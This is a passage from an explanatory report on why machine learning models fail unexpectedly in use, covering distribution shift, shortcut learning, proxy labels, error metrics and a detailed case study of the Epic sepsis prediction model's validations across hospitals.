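# How machine learning models have failed unexpectedly in healthcare, education and security: nine worked cases

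## What it means for a model to fail unexpectedly

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals use such models to pick out patients who may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), schools use them to mark essays, and security firms use them to look for guns in camera footage. Developers normally test a model before anyone uses it, and the test scores are a large part of the case for adopting it. Some models then do much worse in use than in the test.

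In this report, a failure is unexpected if the tests behind the decision to use the system did not predict it. Suppose a screening tool misses one in ten sick patients both in its trials and on the ward. Each miss may be a disaster for somebody, but it isn't unexpected in this sense, because the hospital knew the rate when it bought the tool. If the tool misses six in ten on the ward, the failure is unexpected, because the trials left something out. A failure still counts as unexpected if an outside critic foresaw it but the buyers' evidence pointed the other way.

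### Learning from labelled examples

The usual method is supervised learning, which starts from a collection of cases, each with an input, such as a chest X-ray, and a label. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) defines a label as the value the model has to predict from the input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its predictions come close to the labels. The trained model is a fixed rule for turning an input into an answer. Often the answer is a score between 0 and 1, and the system raises a flag when the score passes a threshold.

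A model with enough internal numbers can store its training cases, so good answers on those cases are little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore split their data at random, train on one part and hold the rest back for testing. A model that does well on the training part but badly on the held-out part has overfitted. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) describes test data as disjoint from training data and has a separate term, production data, for what a system receives once it is in operation.

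The random split makes the test fair but also limits it, because both parts will almost certainly come from the same hospitals, years and cameras. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) state the assumption behind such a test, which is that the same process generated both sets and the same procedure sampled them. Statisticians call such data "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. A good score therefore supports a prediction about further cases from the same source, but it gives no evidence on whether next year's patients, or another city's, come from that source. Geirhos and colleagues think the assumption rarely holds in real-world settings.

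A model's performance can drop even on new data collected to match its original test set. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled photographs, by closely following the original procedures. When they ran 67 models on the new ImageNet set and 34 on the new CIFAR-10 set, performance fell by between 3% and 15%. Neither random sampling error nor developers' tuning to the old test sets seemed to explain the drops, and nobody could identify an obvious change in what the pictures showed.

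External validation is a harder test, in which evaluators run the finished model on data from a place or period not used to build it. This can expose problems that a random split hides, but only in the places and periods the evaluators thought to include.

### Reliability and robustness

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) distinguishes reliability from robustness, using definitions from an ISO/IEC specification. The NIST document is part of a framework that the American standards institute is now revising. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". A reliable system therefore consistently meets its specification in the conditions it was specified for, and a robust system continues to do so when those conditions change.

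A claim that a system is robust is meaningful only if it comes with a list of the changes the system can withstand. According to arc42, a reference site on software quality, another ISO standard defines the robustness of AI systems as holding up "under any circumstances", which no real system could do.

Google's flu model is a good example of a system that was reliable but not robust. In 2008, Google researchers noticed that flu searches tracked the illness's spread in a region, and they built a model that used the searches to predict outbreaks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the model as accurate at first. By 2013 it was overestimating the amount of flu by a factor of two, and in 2015, after several failed repairs, Google quietly dropped it. Google has released few details, so explanations of the failure are partly guesswork. CSET attributes it to changes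 in people's search habits, caused in part by Google's changes to its own product. If that is right, the model was reliable under the conditions of its early years but not robust to a change in how people search.

### Three ways for the data to shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a model and the data the model receives in use. If x is the input and y is the correct answer, the joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of each combination of the two. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define a shift as any case in which the joint distribution in use differs from the one in training. They wrote the paper partly because researchers had been using many names for the same thing and sometimes one name for different things.

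The rules of probability allow two ways of writing the joint distribution:

$$P(x,y) = P(y\mid x)\,P(x) = P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

The form P(y|x)P(x) starts with how common each input is and then gives the chance of each answer for that input. The form P(x|y)P(y) starts with how common each answer is and then gives the chance of each input for that answer. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the first form when the input causes the answer, as in card fraud, where the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They use the second when the answer causes the input, as in medical diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms.

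In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a nursing home might adopt a model that was trained mostly on patients under sixty. The right answer for any given patient record stays the same, but records that were rare in training now make up most of the model's inputs. A trained model is only an approximation, and training puts the most weight on common inputs, so the model can be badly wrong about rare ones with almost no effect on its test score. Those errors lower its accuracy once the rare inputs become common.

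In prevalence shift, the condition becomes rarer or more common, so P(y) changes, but cases look as they did before, so P(x|y) stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift, and other writers call it label shift. In their toy example, a single measurement follows a bell curve centred on −1.5 for negative cases and 1.5 for positive cases. When the two classes are equally common, the best cut-off is 0. If the positive class grows to 80% of cases, the curves stay where they are, but a borderline case is now more likely to be positive. The best cut-off therefore falls, to about −0.23 if each curve has a variance of 0.5, and a model that keeps the old cut-off makes more mistakes than it would with the new one.

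In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, so P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. If a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease, a record that counted as healthy in December might count as ill in January. Where the condition produces the inputs, Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in P(x|y) with P(y) constant, as when a disease begins to cause different symptoms. They consider it the hardest kind of shift that researchers have tackled. When P(x) hasn't changed, an engineer who monitors only the inputs won't notice the problem and will need fresh labels to find it.

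Both factors can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such cases aside because they considered them rarer and impossible to solve. Groh thinks most real shifts are mixed in this way, and the COVID-19 pandemic fits his view. As CSET points out, new policies kept changing how many people fell ill, which the models had to predict, and also how many people got tested and who they were, which changed the models' input data. Groh adds that a shift in the distribution is only a symptom, and that one should look for a change in how the data are generated. That seems right for hospitals and schools, where a new admissions policy can change everything at once. Shifts in only one factor are still worth knowing about, because each kind does different damage and needs a different fix.

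### Shortcuts

How much a shift in the data lowers a model's performance depends on the rule the model has learned. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about their form.

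At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures from the same source cannot distinguish these rules, and the training data did not indicate which one the researchers intended.

Location in this experiment is a spurious correlation, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. A shortcut is a decision rule a model learns that relies on such a cue. The standard example is a model that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails on a cow at the beach. Researchers have also found chest X-ray models relying on marks that identify the hospital.

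Models learn shortcuts readily partly because of the data. Cows stand on grass most of the time, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting far more pictures seldom removes such a correlation. The training procedure also contributes, because it favours any feature that separates the classes, especially a simple one. Once a simple predictor works, the most common training objective does little to make the model use further evidence. Design choices matter too. A convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, could not have used location in the star-and-moon task.

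Animals do something similar. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story, from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle colours but were in fact smelling the paint.

A shortcut does no visible harm while its correlation holds, and it may even raise the test score. The harm appears when a shift breaks the correlation, so a single failure can fall under several headings. Over whole pictures, the cow on the beach is a case of covariate shift, because beach scenes have become more common but a picture of a cow is still a picture of a cow. For grass, the one cue the model uses, it looks like concept shift, because "no grass" used to mean "no cow" and no longer does. It is also a case of shortcut learning, and it exposes a gap in the tests. All of these descriptions are true, and which one is useful depends on whether somebody wants to retrain the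 model, monitor its inputs or write a better test.

### Unmodelled conditions and proxy labels

An unmodelled condition is a feature of the place of use, such as lighting, staffing or camera coverage, that developers did not account for when they designed and tested the model. Groh lists questions that help to find these conditions in advance: who the task is designed for, when and where it takes place, and whether anybody is doing something that might alter the inputs or the labels. Some unmodelled conditions change the data, as when a dim room produces dark photographs, which are a covariate shift. Others do not affect the data, as when a clinic has nobody free to act on the result.

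Models can also fail unexpectedly when they are trained on proxy labels, which are recorded quantities that developers use in place of what they want to predict. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon developed to identify strong candidates from their résumés. Nobody had a record of who was a strong candidate, so the tool was trained on past human decisions instead, and it became biased towards men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of all-women colleges.

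A held-out test cannot reveal this sort of problem. The test cases carry the same kind of label as the training cases, so a high score shows only that the model agrees with the proxy. External validation doesn't help either if the second site records the same proxy. Engineers often call labels "ground truth", but ISO/IEC warns in a note to its definition of the term that such a label need not match the real-world value. Developers turn to proxies because of cost. Paleyes and colleagues observe that experts in medical imaging rarely have time to label a large dataset, and that the cheaper substitutes are imprecise.

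### Measuring errors

Most of these systems sort cases into those that have some condition and those that don't. Measures of how well they do this include sensitivity, the share of true cases that a system flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold for a flag increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the system catches more true cases but also flags more people who don't have the condition.

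AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random true case gets a higher score than a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would not change the AUROC.

The same change would make calibration much worse. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 of the patients it gives a 30% risk turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients very well and still give risks that are far too high or too low.

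The people who receive the flags mostly care about something else, namely how often a flag is correct. This is the positive predictive value, or PPV, and it follows from Bayes' rule. Write D for having the condition and + for a flag. Then

$$P(D\mid +) = \frac{P(+\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(+)}$$

Flags come from people with the condition and from people without it, so P(+) is the sum of the two contributions. The probability of a flag given the condition is the sensitivity. The probability of a flag without the condition is one minus the specificity. With π for the prevalence, P(D), this gives

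$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

Now take an invented system with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. Its developers test it on a ward where 10% of patients have the condition, and a health service then uses it on the general population, where 0.1% do. For every 10,000 people, the numbers come out like this:

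| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 1,000 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 9 |
| People without the condition | 9,000 | 9,990 |
| False flags | 900 | 999 |
| Positive predictive value | 900 / 1,800 = 50% | 9 / 1,008 ≈ 0.9% |

Half of the flags are correct on the ward, compared with one in 112 in the general population. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, and so is overall accuracy, at 90%. With the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 99.91% to bring the PPV back to 50%.

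This is pure prevalence shift, so the AUROC also stays the same, but the model is no longer calibrated. A score that correctly meant a 50% risk on the ward corresponds to a risk of about 0.9% in the general population, yet the model still outputs 50%. Real shifts are usually more complicated than the one in the table. Patients outside a specialist ward tend to have milder disease, which is harder to detect, so sensitivity may fall too.

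Anyone with the formula and a rough idea of the new prevalence could have predicted this. The failure would still be unexpected if the health service had relied on the 50% figure from the ward.

### The model and the system around it

A model makes an error when its output is wrong for the input it received. The larger system, which includes the model, its sensors, its software and the people who act on its output, can fail even when the model makes no error. For example, a gun detector cannot flag a gun that no camera covers, and a correct sepsis alert does not help the patient if nobody on the ward reads it. People can also catch a model's error before it affects a patient, as when a nurse recognises a false alarm.

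For this reason many organisations rely on a human check as the safeguard, but it may not be reliable. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), published by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, cites an experiment in which a robot was supposed to lead 42 people to an exit during a staged fire emergency. The robot passed obvious exits and got lost, but 37 of the 42 kept following it. MITRE attributes this to overtrust, which can also affect professionals in their own field. The experiment covered only one staged emergency, so the exact proportion shouldn't carry much weight, but it shows that organisations can't assume a person overseeing a machine will catch its mistakes.

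People can also trust a model too little, and the invented example gives them good reason to. At a prevalence of 0.1%, staff would see 111 false flags for every correct one. Most of them would soon start dismissing flags unread, including some of the nine correct ones. The model's sensitivity would still be 90%, but fewer than 90% of sick people would get treatment, and no test of the model alone would have measured that difference.

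## The Epic sepsis warning in American hospitals

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection gets out of control and damages the organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024). The main treatments are antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

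Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can identify sepsis with certainty afterwards, but often can't tell while it is unfolding. Hospitals also have an institutional reason to care about sepsis, because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates. In 2018, the software company Epic Systems began to offer a program meant to monitor every patient's record and warn staff a few hours early.

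### How version 1 produced its score

Epic sells electronic health record software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used at the time of Singh's comments. The software included the Epic Sepsis Model, which used the age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures in a patient's record. Epic built the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

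Version 1 was a penalised logistic regression, one of the simpler kinds of machine learning model. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_nx_n)}}$$

The x's are the patient's data and the b's are the weights. Training included a penalty for large weights, which reduced the model's reliance on patterns that arose by chance. Every hospital then got the same weights.

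The software showed the result as a score from 0 to 100 and recalculated it every 15 minutes (Kamran and colleagues report 20 minutes). Each hospital chose the score at which staff would get an alert. Epic suggested a score between five and eight, and the operations committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose six.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, which would mean the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it about four times in five.

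### The Michigan validation

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the claim at Michigan Medicine, which had not supplied any of Epic's training data. They studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis using clinical criteria close to those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, and found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63.

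Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model failed to flag 1,709 of those at a threshold of six. It raised alerts on 6,971 stays in all. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is 843 out of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is 29,775 out of 35,903, or 83%. The positive predictive value is 843 out of 6,971, or 12%. These match the percentages that Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports from the paper.

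About 6.6% of all stays involved sepsis, and an alert slightly less than doubled those odds. Staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they ignored every alert after a patient's first. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a program that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 93% of stays, compared with about 80% for the model.

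Many of the 843 correct alerts were also redundant, because doctors were already treating the patients. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received timely antibiotics. Alerts occurred in 6,971 hospital stays, or about 38 for every patient they might have helped.

False alarms at this rate produce alert fatigue, where staff start dismissing alarms unread. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of about 60% might be a reasonable compromise between limiting fatigue and giving useful warnings. They also point out that a false alarm can do harm even when staff read it, since it may lead to unnecessary antibiotics or pull staff away from a patient who is becoming septic.

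### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the study's configuration hypothetical. It said that a threshold of six suited a rapid response team that wanted to catch more possible cases, while ordinary doctors and nurses should have a higher one. It added that each hospital had to do its own analysis and tuning before switching the alerts on. Epic said that customers had "complete transparency" into the model and pointed to earlier research in which it had predicted sepsis accurately. It also cited the 183 patients in the model's favour, since the hospital might otherwise have missed them.

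A higher threshold would have reduced the 6,128 false alerts, but six was inside Epic's recommended range, and Michigan Medicine used it for its own alerts. More importantly, a model with an AUROC of 0.63 balances missed cases and false alarms poorly at any threshold, and raising the threshold makes it miss even more cases. EHRIntelligence, a trade publication, described a separate study that tried thresholds of eight to ten. Specificity improved, but the model missed a larger share of true cases and flagged the rest later than two standard bedside scores did.

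Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently, but that doesn't settle which difference mattered.

### Billing codes and the time of onset

Singh criticised two choices Epic made in building the model. Its developers counted a patient as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. They also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Both the billing code and the time of intervention are proxy labels, so the model learned to predict the cases that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them.

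Kamran and colleagues later published figures that partly separate the two complaints. They studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital between October 2018 and December 2020, using clinical criteria for sepsis instead of billing codes. When they counted all the model's scores up to the patient's discharge, its AUROC was 0.87, better than Epic had claimed. When they counted only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUROC fell to 0.62, about what the 2021 study had found.

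So a model trained on billing codes could still pick out patients who met a clinical definition of sepsis, provided that late scores counted. Most of the gap at Michigan comes from the disagreement over when to stop counting scores, and little of it from the disagreement over who had sepsis. Training on billing codes may still have made Version 1 worse than it would have been with better labels, but testing that would require retraining it.

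### A score that followed the doctors

Patients usually get treatment before they meet the formal criteria for sepsis. Kamran and colleagues found at least one sign of treatment before that point in 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis. Half of the antibiotic orders in these stays came at least 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. A federal quality measure encourages early treatment by rewarding hospitals for it.

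This is a problem for any model that uses antibiotic orders as an input, as version 1 did. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the record, and the score goes up. When the patient meets the criteria an hour later, the high score counts as a successful early prediction, although the doctor learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer.

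Kamran and colleagues tested for it by moving the cut-off even earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria) or a lactate measurement (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). Any score after that point might reflect what staff already suspected.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
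| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all the stays involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 5% means that an alert before treatment carried almost no information. The AUROC is slightly worse than guessing, probably because of how it was calculated and not because the model had learned something backwards. Each stay was represented by its highest score, and patients who developed sepsis tended to get treatment early, so they had less time to reach a high one.

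Another possible explanation is that sepsis is harder to predict early. By the time patients met the criteria, the typical record contained 79 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 22 when the first sign of treatment appeared. To check this explanation, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its performance fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off earlier, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

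A drop of 0.09 in a model without access to the orders suggests that more than half of Epic's drop of 0.15 came from the difficulty of the task. The rest is consistent with reliance on the clinicians, as is the timing of particular orders. Removing scores after the blood culture order reduced the model's performance most, to 0.53, and doctors may order that test when they already strongly suspect sepsis. Removing scores after the order for fluids made little difference. Similarly, the study described by EHRIntelligence found that, at the higher thresholds, clinicians had first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold.

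Antibiotic orders are an unusual misleading cue because, unlike grass in photos of cows, they correlate with sepsis in every hospital and every year. Testing the model somewhere new wouldn't break that correlation, so it wouldn't expose the model's reliance on these orders. Only an evaluation that measured what staff already knew when the alert arrived would expose it.

### Differences between hospitals

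The model may have done badly at Michigan Medicine because the hospital treats unusually complicated patients. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared the model's performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to 2022. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who already have abnormal readings for other reasons. If so, the model is most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, where sepsis is also less common.

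Later figures support the idea that the model's performance depends on the hospital. In a study published in 2026, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems. The highest figure was as good as any Epic had promised. But poor results also appeared outside Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 in two county emergency departments in Texas, and the 2026 study lists it among several external validations that found poor discrimination and calibration.

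Conditions can also change within a hospital. Andrew Wong and other researchers counted the model's alerts in 24 hospitals before and during the COVID-19 pandemic and found an increase. Kamran and colleagues report that the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as patients without it, despite a large difference in alerts. Both findings can hold because an influx of very ill patients can push far more scores past a fixed threshold without making the ranking worse. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC could therefore have concluded that nothing was wrong even though its nurses were handling more alerts.

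### Version 2 and local tuning

Epic released a second version, a gradient-boosted tree model, in 2022. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether the heart rate is above some value, and gives a number at the end. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Such a model can weigh the same heart rate differently in a feverish patient and a calm one. Version 1 used a weighted sum, which could do this only if its developers had added the combination of heart rate and fever by hand.

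Hospitals can also retrain version 2 on their own records. At Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, Epic set the model's design and inputs. Staff matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023.

Epic also dropped the billing codes. Version 2 learns from a definition called Sepsis-3, which requires organ damage together with a suspected infection. In practice, researchers take an infection as suspected when clinicians have ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so the label still depends on what clinicians do. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated counts as a patient without sepsis. These labels therefore cannot measure how well the model finds the people whom doctors miss altogether.

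*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems: Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each system had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

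| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and on every measure. It also did much better when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

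The thresholds are the strongest argument for local validation, because a vendor can't supply one that suits both Michigan and Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer. Emory would have had many more false alarms if it had used Michigan's threshold of 14.

The last row reflects Epic's advice against relying on the model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. The researchers therefore left out patients who became septic in that hour without one, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those patients as missed lowers the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. The number of patients affected depends on how fast a hospital's staff can draw blood and run the test, not on the quality of the model.

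The evidence that local tuning caused the improvement is thin, and the practice has much less support than local validation. All four sites had tuned the model, so there was no untuned version to compare it with, and Epic had changed the algorithm and the label at the same time. Dutta and colleagues think local training may explain why their own results were as good as Epic's internal ones. However, three hospitals that ran the untuned version got an AUROC of 0.86, well within the range of the four tuned sites, though they used a somewhat different method.

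Hospitals have adopted version 2 gradually. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using it for live predictions. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues ran the tuned model silently at Mass General Brigham, so that it produced scores but no alerts. This avoids a problem with testing a live system, where an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders can make the patient meet the Sepsis-3 criteria and the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, although sepsis rates at their sites didn't change after the sites introduced the new model.

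Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis, across 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. Under Sepsis-3, there were 5,832 cases and the AUROC was 0.89. Under SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals, there were 2,366 cases and the AUROC was 0.94. Under the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, which is meant for public health surveillance, there were 3,881 cases and the AUROC was 0.85.

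The definitions rank differently on false alarms. At a balanced threshold for each definition, the positive predictive value was 11.4% for Sepsis-3, 6.8% for SEP-1 and 5.9% for the CDC's definition. SEP-1 has the highest AUROC, but its positive predictive value is well below that of Sepsis-3, largely because it counts so few cases. A hospital administrator who wants to improve the SEP-1 figures and a doctor who wants to catch Sepsis-3 cases could draw different conclusions about the software from the same test.

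The mix of patients matters at least as much as the definition. About two thirds of the encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. It is fairly easy to rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with pneumonia. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. The mix of patients may also explain part of the spread between the four health systems, because half of the encounters at Emory and MetroHealth, which had the best scores, lasted about five hours or less.

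Dutta and colleagues repeated the check for label leakage and found no meaningful loss of performance when they excluded scores recorded after clinicians ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. Excluding scores recorded after the first lactate order did reduce the AUROC for Sepsis-3, from 0.89 to 0.75. Label leakage, which undermined version 1, therefore looks much smaller in version 2, though it may not be entirely gone. False alarms remain a problem. Even at very high thresholds, which few patients reached, the positive predictive value never exceeded 50%.

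### Counting patients or counting predictions

Most of these AUROCs were calculated from one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the model both by patient and by individual prediction, using the same 31,951 stays at three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. They used the untuned version 2, running silently, with the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

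Measuring the model's performance per prediction instead of per patient lowered its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.62. Its positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means that the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis at the end of a three-day stay, by which time the model has produced 288 scores. The score crosses the threshold on the first morning, for no good reason, and again five hours before sepsis begins. The per-patient method of Tuttle and colleagues uses only the scores from the last eight hours before sepsis, so it counts this patient as a success. It leaves out the false alarm on the first morning, although a nurse had to deal with it.

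For patients without sepsis, the method instead takes the highest score from the whole stay. Half of these patients stayed less than five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. The typical patient with sepsis stayed nearly a week. Tuttle and colleagues argue that choosing the window based on when sepsis later began makes the result too optimistic, since nobody on the ward knows that time in advance.

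For the per-prediction count, they went through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. This is closer to what a nurse wants to know when an alert appears, but the choice of time windows is arbitrary, and a different choice would give a different count.

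The figure of 0.62 is also low compared with other per-prediction results for version 2. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and the four health systems got between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Their models were tuned, which may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged it. Sepsis and high scores are both concentrated in the first hours after arrival, so pooling all hours improves a model's measured performance if it gives new arrivals higher scores, while comparing patients at the same hour removes that advantage.

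Hospitals often respond to excessive alerts by muting them for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this. In their simulation, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that with an eight-hour mute, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. They attribute this to patients who eventually develop sepsis but often set off a false alarm earlier, which mutes the later, timely alert. Muting might still be worthwhile if staff would otherwise ignore all alerts, but a hospital should test the model with muting applied, not just the model alone.

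### Sepsis Watch outside Duke

Besides local retraining, a different model design may help address differences between hospitals. Duke University's Sepsis Watch is a deep learning model that fills in the gaps between irregular measurements and then processes them as a sequence, so it can use the course of an illness as well as the latest readings. Its developers trained it on patients at a large academic hospital from October 2014 to December 2015 and tested it on patients at the same hospital from March to August 2018, so the test did not measure how well it works elsewhere.

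Researchers have since tested Sepsis Watch at several sites in a community hospital system, and it performed well, although such a move often reveals a model's weaknesses. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite that test when they say that version 2's AUROC was generally lower than that of Sepsis Watch and two other leading systems. A model from one academic hospital can evidently work in quite different ones, so version 1's poor results weren't an inevitable consequence of using it elsewhere.

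The comparison with Epic is loose, however, because nobody ran the two models on the same patients in that test. Duke's original definition of sepsis also required a blood culture order, and the model's inputs included medications. Together these can cause label leakage, so a high AUROC for Sepsis Watch would need the same check on scores from before treatment.

### Effects on patients

The evidence on whether the alerts led to earlier treatment is mixed. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) describes the best result for version 1. In a randomised trial in an emergency department, patients with sepsis got antibiotics faster and spent fewer days in hospital when their doctors received the alerts. The randomised design makes this stronger evidence than most, but the alerts also went to pharmacists, so the faster treatment may be partly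 due to the pharmacists and the routine around the alert.

A retrospective study of another emergency department, covering February to June 2019, found that the model made no difference to how soon patients with sepsis got antibiotics (Healio, *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics*, 2022). Kamran and colleagues think their results help explain this, since a score that rises after the doctor has ordered antibiotics can't make the doctor order them earlier.

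The only encouraging study of version 1's effect on deaths is by Cull and colleagues, who compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. Dutta and colleagues give this study little weight. It used billing codes to identify sepsis, and a hospital is likely to diagnose more mild cases during a campaign against sepsis, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves.

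The wider research on sepsis prediction tools has the same weakness. AHRQ, a federal agency for health care research, reviewed work published from 2018 to August 2023 and found eight primary studies that qualified for full review. Another 36 had compared patients before and after a tool was introduced, without a separate comparison group. For version 2, the silent test at Mass General Brigham could not have changed anyone's treatment, and Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths.

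## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

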